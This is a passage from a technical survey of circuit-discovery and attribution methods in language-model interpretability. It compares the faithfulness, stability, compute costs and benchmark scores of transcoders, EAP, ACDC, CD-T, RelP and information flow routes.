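Two scores measure how much of a graph this affects. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the share of the output's explanation that we can trace back to the tokens. Small errors accumulate along a path, so if 95% of the input at each step comes from features, only 81% of the explanation is left after four steps. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer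 transcoders, reports a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

Transcoders reconstruct less accurately than autoencoders in some models but not in others. According to the survey, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda found that transcoders matched or beat autoencoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, but Google's Gemma Scope release found them strictly worse in six layers of Gemma 2 2B. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to an image generator, found transcoders about equal or slightly better in all six comparisons.

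Graphs small enough to read can also leave out most of a behaviour. According to the survey, the feature circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Larger circuits scored much higher but had too many nodes to study one by one.

### What transcoders add to neurons

Transcoders introduce reconstruction error, which neuron graphs avoid if they keep every neuron. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked what transcoders offer in return for this error. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were close copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies typically made up about half of all feature activations. For all but one of the transcoders tested, they also made up at least 40% of the attribution graph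 nodes in the last third of the layers.

The neuron copies also match the model's derivatives better than a transcoder's other features do. This matters because an edge weight is a derivative. The researchers compared the derivatives of a transcoder with those of the MLP it replaces in Gemma 3 4B. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, the neuron copies alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. Edges through those other features may therefore describe the transcoder's computation rather than the model's.

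Next, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the result. This reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than a transcoder but preserved the model's predictions better, so some of what transcoders reconstruct has little influence on the model's behavior. With 10 to 100 active units per layer, Gemma Scope transcoders beat neurons on the replacement score, but TopK transcoders, another common type, did not.

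Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at representing specific phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while the best neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each respond to several things, whereas the transcoder had features for "red" alone. The authors are unsure how far the model itself represents such features. They mainly studied ordinary transcoders and ran only preliminary tests on the cross-layer kind that Anthropic uses.

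### When an intervention changes which features are active

An attribution graph includes only the features that were active in the ordinary run, so its predictions can be wrong when an intervention activates others. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) showed how often this happens for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features. Suppose an autoencoder keeps the top two of three features with scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the graph predicts that the second feature falls from 3 to 2.8. But the third feature now has the higher score and takes its place, so the second falls to 0 and the third rises from 0 to 2.9.

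Switching off one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, across five public pairs of autoencoders. In one pair for Pythia-70M, the median error of the graph's predictions was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Li's correction, which applies the predicted changes to every feature's score and then selects the top features again, reduced the error to 0.121. In a pair that keeps every feature with a positive score, the uncorrected error was only 0.075, so the error comes mainly from the fixed cutoff.

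The corrected graph predicted features better than the ordinary graph but predicted the model's output worse. Li inserted the predicted features into the model and measured the change in its preference for the correct verb. The average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the corrected one, which was worse than predicting no change (0.237). When one feature replaces another, the reconstruction changes sharply although the model's activation barely changes. The reconstruction error changes in the opposite direction and cancels most of that change, but the test held the error constant, as an error node does.

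The same problem grows over several layers. Li predicted features two layers ahead using the features of the layer in between, with an error of at least 0.88. Differentiating through both layers of the model without converting to features in the middle gave an error of 0.053.

### Stability across training runs and prompts

If a graph describes the model, retraining the transcoder from a different random start should give much the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. When each transcoder had about 256,000 features, only around 20,400 had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of those were copies of neurons. The layer has a similar number of neurons, 20,480, if we count positive and negative activations separately. Quadrupling the number of features raised the matches only to about 22,000, so larger transcoders mostly added features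 that another run would not reproduce.

Matching features one to one may be too strict, because one run can split a feature that another run keeps whole. Li allowed each feature to correspond to a combination of several features from the other run. This recovered 57% of a whole graph, by squared size, compared with 22% for one-to-one matching. On the features active in the first run, it recovered 85%, but this fell to 47% when the second graph kept only its own active features. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. Some of the disagreement between published graphs may therefore come from the rule for choosing which features to display.

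Graphs also vary with the prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models encode concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, using 100 prompts for each. The graphs differed in their less important nodes, but the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random ones. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), two random draws of examples for the same behaviour in Gemma 2 2B gave circuits whose edges had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for flattering the user. The researchers computed a direction from each circuit to change the behaviour, and the directions from the two draws were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each direction averages over all the features in its circuit, so replacing some of the edges changes it little.

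## What each method costs to run

The simplest way to compare how much compute these methods need is to count forward and backward passes through the model. A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass here, because the software needs gradients only for activations and not for weights.

### Passes per prompt

Let N be the number of nodes, E the number of edges, and Z the number of points at which integrated gradients computes a gradient. In GPT-2 small, the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs make 156 nodes, and Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges. Their graph gives every head separate inputs for its query, key and value, so an earlier component can have three edges to the same head. (Hanna and colleagues' count of 32,491 is lower by 432 because it leaves out the links between these inputs and the head itself.)

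By the same count, Llama 3.1 8B has 1,056 nodes and about 1.6 million edges, since it has 32 layers of 32 heads. Each group of four heads shares keys and values, so counting shared inputs once would roughly halve the number of edges.

| Method | Passes per prompt | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of nodes | N + 2 forward | 158 | 1,058 |
| Exact patching of edges | E + 2 forward | 32,925 | 1.6 million |
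| ACDC | up to E + 2 forward | up to 32,925 | up to 1.6 million |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 | 3 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, Z = 5 | Z + 2 forward, Z backward | 12 | 12 |
| Information flow routes | 1 forward, plus vector arithmetic | 1 | 1 |
| CD-T | up to N decomposed passes per round | up to 156 per round | up to 1,056 per round |
| RelP, paired | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 | 3 |
| RelP, unpaired | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 | 2 |

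The two extra passes in patching are the ordinary runs on the clean and counterfactual prompts. CD-T also needs average activations, which take one forward pass per reference prompt to compute but can be reused for every source. Its pruning step adds a forward pass for each head it tests for removal.

The number of passes ACDC needs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write. Llama 3.1 8B has 6.8 times as many nodes as GPT-2 small and 48 times as many edges, which is still enough to rule out patching every edge. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched single heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the slowest task took 97 minutes, or about 5.7 seconds per head. At that rate, patching the model's 1.6 million edges would take more than three months.

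### Why CD-T is faster than ACDC

CD-T needs about as many passes per round as exact patching of nodes. It needs far fewer than ACDC, mainly because GPT-2 small has 211 times as many edges as nodes. Hsu and colleagues estimate that a decomposed pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and often less because the software can cache everything before the source and stop at the target. The average head in a 12-layer model has 5.5 layers after it, so caching saves roughly half the work when the target is the output.

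CD-T can also save time by processing many sources in one batch, since they don't depend on each other. ACDC has to test edges in sequence because each decision depends on the edges it has already removed. But exact patching of nodes can use both caching and batching, so neither gives CD-T an advantage over it.

In principle, CD-T could avoid repeating the decomposition in each round. The way it splits a source's activation doesn't depend on the target, so a single pass from each source to the output could record that source's score for every later head, and later rounds could look up these scores. The published algorithm instead reruns the decomposition for each new set of targets.

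CD-T needs a decomposed pass for each source node, while the gradient methods, EAP and RelP, need three passes in total, so the difference grows as the nodes become smaller. Treating each head at each position of a 20-token prompt as a separate node gives 2,880 sources in GPT-2 small. If the nodes are individual MLP neurons, Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 sources per position.

RelP takes the same amount of compute as EAP, since it changes only the rules of the backward pass. The unpaired version saves one forward pass. The graphs that Arora and colleagues draw between neurons take more compute, because they need the derivative of each target neuron with respect to earlier neurons. Ordinary gradient software computes this with one backward pass per target, so a graph of 1,000 neurons can take up to 1,000 backward passes.

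Information flow routes need the fewest passes, but the pass count doesn't include the work of scoring edges. On a 100-token prompt, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million edges when each head and source token counts separately. Scoring an edge means measuring the distance between a vector of 4,096 entries and the sum it contributes to, which takes about 16,000 operations. By this rough count, scoring every edge adds about 5% to the compute for a forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter model. The number of edges grows with the square of the prompt's length, so at 2,000 tokens the scoring would take about as much compute as the pass itself. The threshold search visits only part of the graph and usually needs much less.

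### Memory

An ordinary forward pass can discard each layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them, but patching has to keep the counterfactual outputs of all nodes. For a 1,000-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, at two bytes per number, these outputs take up 8.7 GB if the software stores every head's output as a full residual vector. Storing the 128 numbers that each head computes before the output matrix instead reduces the total to about 0.5 GB, and the software can reconstruct the full vectors from them.

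EAP and RelP also need activation differences, and the backward pass needs intermediate values from every layer. I estimate that the main memory requirements for the same prompt are about 2.8 GB for the MLPs and 2 GB for the attention weights.

The number of attention weights grows with the square of the prompt's length, so they take up most of the memory on long prompts unless the software recomputes them during the backward pass. Integrated gradients needs no more memory than EAP because it can add up the gradients one point at a time.

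CD-T has no backward pass, but it carries a relevant and an irrelevant part for every activation. According to Hsu and colleagues, one decomposition, including the ordinary forward pass, uses less than three times the memory of a forward pass alone. Processing several sources in a batch is faster but multiplies the memory used.

Information flow routes don't need a backward pass either. The largest objects the method needs to store are the vectors that make up a single sum. At the last token of a 1,000-token prompt, one attention layer with 32 heads adds up 32,000 vectors, which take 262 MB in Llama 3.1 8B. The search can score one state at a time and then discard its vectors.

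### Published timings

The most direct comparison comes from Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which describes the CircuitKIT library. They ran several methods on IOI in GPT-2 small with the same number of prompts. The other two comparisons are older:

| Source | Prompts | Fast methods | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
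| Ferrando and Voita | 50 for IOI | Information flow routes: 5 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Hsu and colleagues | 25 for IOI, 100 each for greater-than and docstring | CD-T: seconds; EAP: similar | Often hours |
| Seth and colleagues | 256 for the search, 256 for evaluation | CD-T: 25 seconds; EAP: 66 seconds; EAP with integrated gradients: 87 seconds | 55 minutes |

Ferrando and Voita took the 8 minutes in the first row from Conmy and colleagues and didn't rerun ACDC on their own hardware. Conmy and colleagues used an A100, a data-centre GPU, and didn't split the heads into queries, keys and values, which leaves about 11,600 edges instead of 32,923. Their larger runs, which kept more than 10% of the edges, sometimes took several hours, so the ratio of about 100 could be much higher with other settings.

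ACDC tests each removal and returns one circuit for all 50 prompts, while information flow routes give a separate, untested graph for each prompt. Most of the 5 seconds probably went into scoring edges and other overhead, since an A100 runs a forward pass of GPT-2 small on 50 short prompts in a small fraction of a second.

Hsu and colleagues ran all three methods on an A100 and reported that ACDC took hours, which is puzzling. They describe the comparison as one between nodes, and removing each of 144 heads in turn would take less than three minutes even at one second per test. The long runtime suggests that ACDC still searched the edges and that the researchers derived node scores from the result. If so, much of CD-T's speed advantage comes from solving a smaller problem.

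The CircuitKIT timings include evaluation as well as the search, and the paper doesn't name the GPU. Methods that need fewer passes weren't always faster. CD-T's whole run took 25 seconds, so if evaluation takes equally long for every method, EAP's search took at least 41 seconds, even though it needs far fewer passes than CD-T. On a model this small, software differences evidently matter more than the number of passes. The gap between ACDC and the other methods is too large for software differences to explain, but the order of the faster methods may change on a larger model. The comparison has no timings for RelP or information flow routes.

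Another CircuitKIT experiment supports the pass counts more clearly. In Llama 3.2 1B, EAP took 82 seconds to score 528 nodes and 77 seconds to score about 1.18 million neurons and attention channels. With integrated gradients, the times were 140 and 147 seconds. Scoring more than 2,000 times as many units took about the same time, as we would expect from methods that score everything in the same backward pass.

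The time for a single run also excludes the extra time needed to try other circuit sizes. EAP and RelP rank all components once, so a researcher can choose any size afterwards. Information flow routes can reuse stored activations with a new threshold. ACDC must repeat its search for each threshold, and CD-T must repeat later rounds if a different selection of heads changes the targets.

### Making patching faster

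Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on only the edges that remain, so that patching doesn't have to cover the whole model. If EAP keeps 1,000 edges, ACDC needs about 1,000 tests instead of 32,923. On the docstring task, this combination also recovered the manual circuit better than EAP alone.

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to path patching. It first discards heads using two scores that take little compute. One combines the size of a head's weights with its activations, and the other uses the difference between its activations on the clean and counterfactual prompts. The method keeps any head that either score selects, which removes 56% of the heads on average, and runs path patching on the remaining heads.

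Running path patching on only a subset of heads reduced computation by a factor of 2.45 to 14.87 across five tasks and four models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-7B. Computation can fall by more than the number of heads does because path patching tests pairs of heads. For example, keeping 44% of the heads leaves only about 19% of the pairs. However, the faster search missed some of the heads that full path patching found.

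### The researcher's time

For a new task, preparing the prompts can take longer than running the method. EAP and paired RelP subtract activations position by position, so both prompts must have the same number of tokens, with the relevant words in matching positions. In one task that Andersen and colleagues used, the prompt "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't" begins with "So" only to make it as long as its counterpart, which starts with "That person". Switching models can require further changes. GPT-2 tokenizes the last two digits of a year as one token, but Qwen2.5 tokenizes them as two, so the researchers had to rewrite the metric for the greater-than task.

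Seth and colleagues consider preparing prompt pairs the main practical reason circuit research has stayed with a few standard tasks. Their library can fill templates from a table of data and discard pairs that don't align. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, it kept 265 of 334 pairs. It can also create counterfactuals automatically, such as by swapping one name for another, but prompts about safety may contain nothing suitable to change.

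Methods that don't need prompt pairs still require other choices, such as the threshold for information flow routes, the reference set for CD-T and the propagation rules for unpaired RelP. CD-T and RelP also take extra work to adapt to new architectures. For example, CircuitKIT's version of CD-T uses approximations for rotary position encodings and gated MLPs, neither of which GPT-2 has. Once written and checked, these rules can be reused for every task on that architecture, whereas methods that need pairs require new counterfactual prompts for each task.

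## Whether the circuits agree with those found by patching

A contribution method can agree with patching in three ways: its scores can correlate with the effects of exact patching, its circuit can overlap with a reference circuit found by patching, and its circuit can stay faithful when researchers ablate everything outside it. A method that passes one of these tests may fail another.

### Why the three tests can disagree

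Take the function max(a, b) again, with both inputs at 1 on the prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Replacing either input alone doesn't change the output, so exact patching scores both at zero. A method that reproduced these scores perfectly would leave both inputs out, and its circuit would output 0. Perfect correlation with patching scores can therefore go with zero faithfulness. A circuit with only a and a circuit with only b each produce the full output, so two perfectly faithful circuits can have zero overlap.

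High overlap can also mislead. If ten heads pass a name along in a chain, a circuit missing one of them overlaps almost completely with the right one, but the name never reaches the output. Correlation can mislead too, because a few large effects dominate it. Suppose five components have true effects of 10, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and a method scores them 10, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The correlation is 0.97, but only one of the method's top three components is in the true top three.

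Researchers have mostly tested each contribution method in a different way, so the results are hard to compare. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correlated RelP's scores with patching effects. Hsu and colleagues compared CD-T's ranking with circuits found manually and tested its faithfulness. Ferrando and Voita checked whether the heads in manually found circuits were active.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

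The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) applies the same faithfulness test to many methods, using GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Besides IOI, the tasks are adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt (MCQA), and school science questions from ARC, a collection with an easy and a challenge set. Not every model can do every task, so there are 11 combinations of model and task.

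In each test, the circuit runs on the clean prompt while all other edges carry their activations from the counterfactual prompt. A good circuit keeps the model's preference for the right answer even though the rest of the network is processing a prompt that calls for something else. The benchmark builds nine circuits from a method's scores, with between 0.1% and 50% of the model's edges, and adds the full model as a tenth point. In GPT-2 small, the smallest circuit has 32 edges. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two measures are

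$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits do the task better and, like faithfulness, can exceed 1. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size match the model. The benchmark therefore normally selects edges by highest score when measuring CPR and by largest absolute score when measuring CMD.

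Random circuits score about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD. We would expect these scores from circuits that do nothing at any size up to 50%, since the straight line from that point to the full model has a quarter of the area below it.

Small circuits have little effect on the measures. Circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for 80% of the area, and circuits with less than 1% account for about 1% of it. If a method's circuits fail completely with up to 1% of the edges and match the model from 2% on, its CMD is about 0.014, which rounds to 0.01. A method can therefore get an excellent score even if its circuits fail at the sizes a person could read.

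### How information flow routes scored

The nodes in Ferrando and Voita's graph are states of the residual stream, so *MIB* had to adapt the method to a graph of heads and MLPs. It scores the edge from $u$ to $v$ with the original importance formula, taking $u$'s output as the part and $v$'s whole input as the sum. The scores of the edges into a node add to 1, so they aren't comparable between nodes. If a component had only one incoming edge, that edge would score 1 however little the component mattered. The benchmark therefore uses a greedy search, which starts at the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far.

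This search still doesn't account for how much the receiving node matters. Suppose the last MLP supplies 30% of the final vector and head A supplies 20%. If an earlier MLP supplies half of the last MLP's input, the search adds that edge (0.5) before head A's (0.2), although the edge accounts for only 15% of the final vector (half of 30%). A search that multiplied the shares might do better, so the results below apply to this adaptation and may not hold for other versions of the method.

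| Task and model | CMD, random | CMD, routes | CMD, EAP | CPR, random | CPR, routes | CPR, EAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| IOI, Qwen 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| IOI, Gemma 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.29 |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
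| MCQA, Qwen 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| MCQA, Gemma 2 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 1.49 |
| MCQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| ARC easy, Gemma 2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| ARC easy, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| ARC challenge, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.82 |

The average CMD is 0.72 for random circuits, 0.61 for information flow routes and 0.08 for EAP. The benchmark's summary that information flow routes do significantly better than random in most cases is too favorable, because they do worse than random in three of the 11 cases and hardly better in two more. Even the 0.42 for GPT-2 is poor. Even if the circuits with up to 20% of the edges did nothing, the larger ones would have to fall short of the model by 27% on average to produce that score.

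The result for Llama on IOI is the worst. A CPR below 0.25 means that faithfulness was negative at some sizes, so those circuits favoured the wrong name even more than the fully ablated model did. However, the two published scores can't both be right. The method has no negative scores, so CPR and CMD use the same circuits, and since $f + |1 - f|$ is never less than 1, they must add up to at least 1. Here they add up to 0.92. On the benchmark's private test set the scores are 0.11 and 0.89, which do add up to 1 and are just as bad.

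The exception is arithmetic, where information flow routes have a higher CPR than EAP but a worse CMD. This may be because the counterfactual prompt replaces both numbers, so fewer of the components that process the clean prompt behave identically on the counterfactual.

### RelP on Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the same benchmark, but only with Llama 3.1. They replaced the gradients in EAP and in EAP with integrated gradients by RelP's, and reported the better variant. Their CMD scores compare with the benchmark's own results as follows:

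| Task | EAP | EAP with integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MCQA | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| ARC easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| ARC challenge | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

They call RelP the best-performing attribution method on the benchmark, but the table doesn't support this. RelP outperforms all the others only on the ARC challenge set. Plain EAP beats it on MCQA and on the easy set, and the two are equal on average.

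This is surprising because RelP's scores correlated much better with exact patching in earlier tests. But a method doesn't need a good correlation to find faithful circuits. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching's scores for MLPs correlated only weakly with the true effects on IOI, yet EAP has a CMD of 0.03 on that task.

Llama 3.1 also leaves little room for improvement on IOI and arithmetic, because EAP's CMD is already close to 0 on both. Qwen 2.5 would be a better test. On IOI, its CMD is 0.15 with EAP and 0.02 with integrated gradients, so a better estimate of the gradient helps there.

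### The counterfactual prompt in the test

The benchmark's ablation favours methods that use its counterfactual prompts to find circuits. *MIB* includes two versions of EAP that differ only in whether they estimate the effect of replacing activations with their means or with counterfactual activations. On IOI in GPT-2, the first has a CMD of 0.29 and the second 0.03. *MIB* notes that this is expected, because the second version estimates exactly what the test measures.

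This happens because the test doesn't really ablate a component that behaves the same on both prompts. Its replacement activation equals the original, so it keeps working whether or not the circuit contains it. Information flow routes give such components high scores, and each of their edges counts toward the circuit's edge limit without improving its faithfulness. Ferrando and Voita removed generic heads from their IOI results by subtracting the scores on contrasting prompts, but the benchmark's version omits that step.

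Averaged over the 11 combinations, EAP with mean activations has a CMD of 0.19. Removing the counterfactual activations therefore raises EAP's CMD by 0.12, which is about a fifth of its 0.53 lead over information flow routes, so most of the gap must have other causes. One is that even with mean activations, EAP starts from the logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual one, while the scores of information flow routes don't depend on which answers the test compares.

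### A model with a known circuit

It would be better to compare circuits with a circuit known to be correct than with the results of patching. *MIB* therefore trains a small transformer to carry out a simplified version of the IOI circuit, following an earlier benchmark, InterpBench. The model has six layers with four heads each. Because the circuit's edges are known, *MIB* can use AUROC to measure how well each method ranks them. CD-T's tests used the same measure for heads instead of edges.

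| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP with mean activations | 0.78 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 |

Information flow routes do about as well here as EAP. Counterfactual activations also lose their advantage, since EAP ranks the edges slightly better with mean activations. Small differences mean little, though, because random scores gave 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests an error of at least a few hundredths.

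Exact edge patching did worse than random scores, although it measures the effects that EAP estimates. *MIB* offers two explanations for its disappointing results in general. Exact patching is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together. Neither easily explains an AUROC of 0.28, which is far below chance. Reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.72, so the scores do carry information about the circuit. Perhaps many of the circuit's edges had large negative effects, or a sign was wrong somewhere. Whatever the cause, a single small model in which exact patching fails this badly is a doubtful standard for other methods.

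The model is also an easy case for information flow routes. Its developers trained it specifically for IOI, so it needs few of the general-purpose components that a language model uses on all text. The method tends to include those components by mistake. The result suggests that the method can rank the edges of a simple circuit, but not that it can find that circuit in a large model that does many other things.

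### Reference circuits and CD-T

Researchers found the manual circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstrings by patching, so CD-T's AUC of 97% measures agreement with patching on particular templates, as those researchers interpreted the results. If CD-T correctly credited a head that patching had missed, its AUC would fall.

Seth and colleagues give an example of how far overlap and faithfulness can diverge. They ran several methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, including their own implementation of CD-T. They tested the circuits with two kinds of ablation and counted how many of 15 well-known IOI heads appeared among each method's top 15 components. In the table, EAP-GP is a version of integrated gradients that follows a path adapted to the model instead of a straight line.

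| Method | Faithfulness, counterfactual ablation | Faithfulness, zero ablation | Known heads in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |

CD-T ranks below the three versions of EAP under counterfactual ablation but above them under zero ablation. EAP-GP finds the most known heads but keeps only about a fifth of the performance under zero ablation. ACDC scores low partly because the comparison forces its set of edges into a fixed number of nodes.

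Seth and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that CD-T found a faithful circuit that shares no heads with the known one. They measured overlap only among the top 15 components but tested larger circuits for faithfulness, so CD-T's circuit may well contain known heads that ranked lower. The top 15 included all 12 of GPT-2 small's MLPs. This seems more likely to be because CD-T scores MLPs and heads on different scales than because it found another mechanism. Keeping every MLP probably also made the circuit more faithful under zero ablation, since zeroing MLPs is especially disruptive.

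These results also don't directly contradict the 97% AUC from Hsu and colleagues, who ranked only heads and left all MLPs intact. The remaining three components in CD-T's top 15 were heads outside the known set. Ranking three of the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit above all 26 heads in it would lower the AUC by only 3/118, or 2.5 percentage points, so a ranking can start with three wrong heads and still have an AUC of 97.5%.

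CD-T has no published scores on *MIB*, even for the benchmark's model with a known circuit. The way the benchmark measures circuit size would put CD-T at a disadvantage, because CD-T scores nodes, and the benchmark counts including a node as including all its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the model's edges, so it wouldn't fit into any of the benchmark's four smallest circuits. Attribution patching of single entries in the components' output vectors, which the benchmark also treats as nodes, has a CMD of 0.38 on IOI in GPT-2, compared with 0.03 for edges. A fair test would compare CD-T with other methods that score whole heads and MLPs, using the same prompts and ablation.

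### Disagreement among patching methods

Patching methods also disagree with each other, which limits how much we can expect other methods to agree with them. In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to submit new methods to *MIB*. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, all of which use counterfactual prompts. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the best method depended on the measure.

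One team scored entire paths from the input to the logits instead of single edges. On IOI, its method had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen 2.5. Exact edge patching worsens similarly in *MIB*, from 0.02 to 0.49. Success on GPT-2, the model used in most tests of contribution methods, is evidently a poor predictor of success on other models, even for methods that intervene directly.

Another team noticed that some edges scored positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another from the same task, so they resampled the training data and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. According to Arad and colleagues, this and two other changes to how the team selected edges gave some of the best CMD scores. But on MCQA in Llama 3.1 the CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 from ordinary integrated gradients.

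The third team averaged the scores of several methods. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined three versions of EAP with edge pruning, which learns which edges to keep. Across three combinations of model and task, the combined method had an average CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for EAP with integrated gradients, and both had an average CMD of 0.03. The gain suggests that the methods make partly different errors. The team also tried adding information flow routes but left them out because the results were clearly weaker.

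A CPR of 1.83 also means the circuits favor the right answer much more strongly than the model does. Such circuits perform the task well but don't describe how the model combines evidence for and against its answer.

More recent work compares the circuits themselves. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times on each of several versions of their copying task, using fresh examples of the same kind each time. The average overlap between repeated runs, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.39 in the largest. Circuits from EAP and from EAP with integrated gradients overlapped with ACDC's by 0.28 to 0.60. An overlap of 0.4 with one ACDC circuit can therefore be as good as ACDC's agreement with itself, so researchers need several runs of the reference method to judge whether an overlap is good.

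Much of the variation made no difference to the task. In all models except the smallest, the edges shared by most versions of the task recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Edges that appeared in only one version recovered none of it by themselves, and only 1 to 2% of them reappeared in all three runs. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six models where the rules demonstrably used different components, the tests detected differences in the circuits' function as well as their structure.

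Makou and colleagues' results for EAP also differ from those in *MIB*. In the three largest Pythia models, circuits from EAP with integrated gradients recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%. The researchers suggest that choosing the highest-scoring edges one by one can leave them disconnected. ACDC's circuits in these models contained only about 3 to 9% of the edges. Circuits in that size range contribute little to *MIB*'s scores, so a method can score well on the benchmark even if its small circuits recover little accuracy. The studies also used different models, tasks and metrics.

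Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers ablate a circuit. A looser test keeps all outgoing edges of every component with at least one edge in the circuit. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. Tests of whole heads, such as CD-T's, also keep all outgoing edges, so their faithfulness scores aren't comparable with those for circuits of edges.

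Overlap also depends on the size of the nodes. In the study by Li and Subramani, circuits from RelP and from EAP with integrated gradients overlapped even less for single neurons (Jaccard index 0.16) than for heads and MLPs (0.23). Each task's circuit contained only nodes that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the task's examples. These nodes made up 78 to 89% of a typical example's circuit for heads and MLPs, depending on the method, but only 4 to 5% for neurons.

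A comparison of two neuron circuits for a whole task therefore ignores nearly all the neurons that either method selected on a given prompt, though those neurons may still matter. Removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, a far larger gap than for heads and MLPs. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation. The circuits that recur most reliably across examples are thus the least specific to a task, and two methods could agree well on such a circuit only because both selected components that every task needs.
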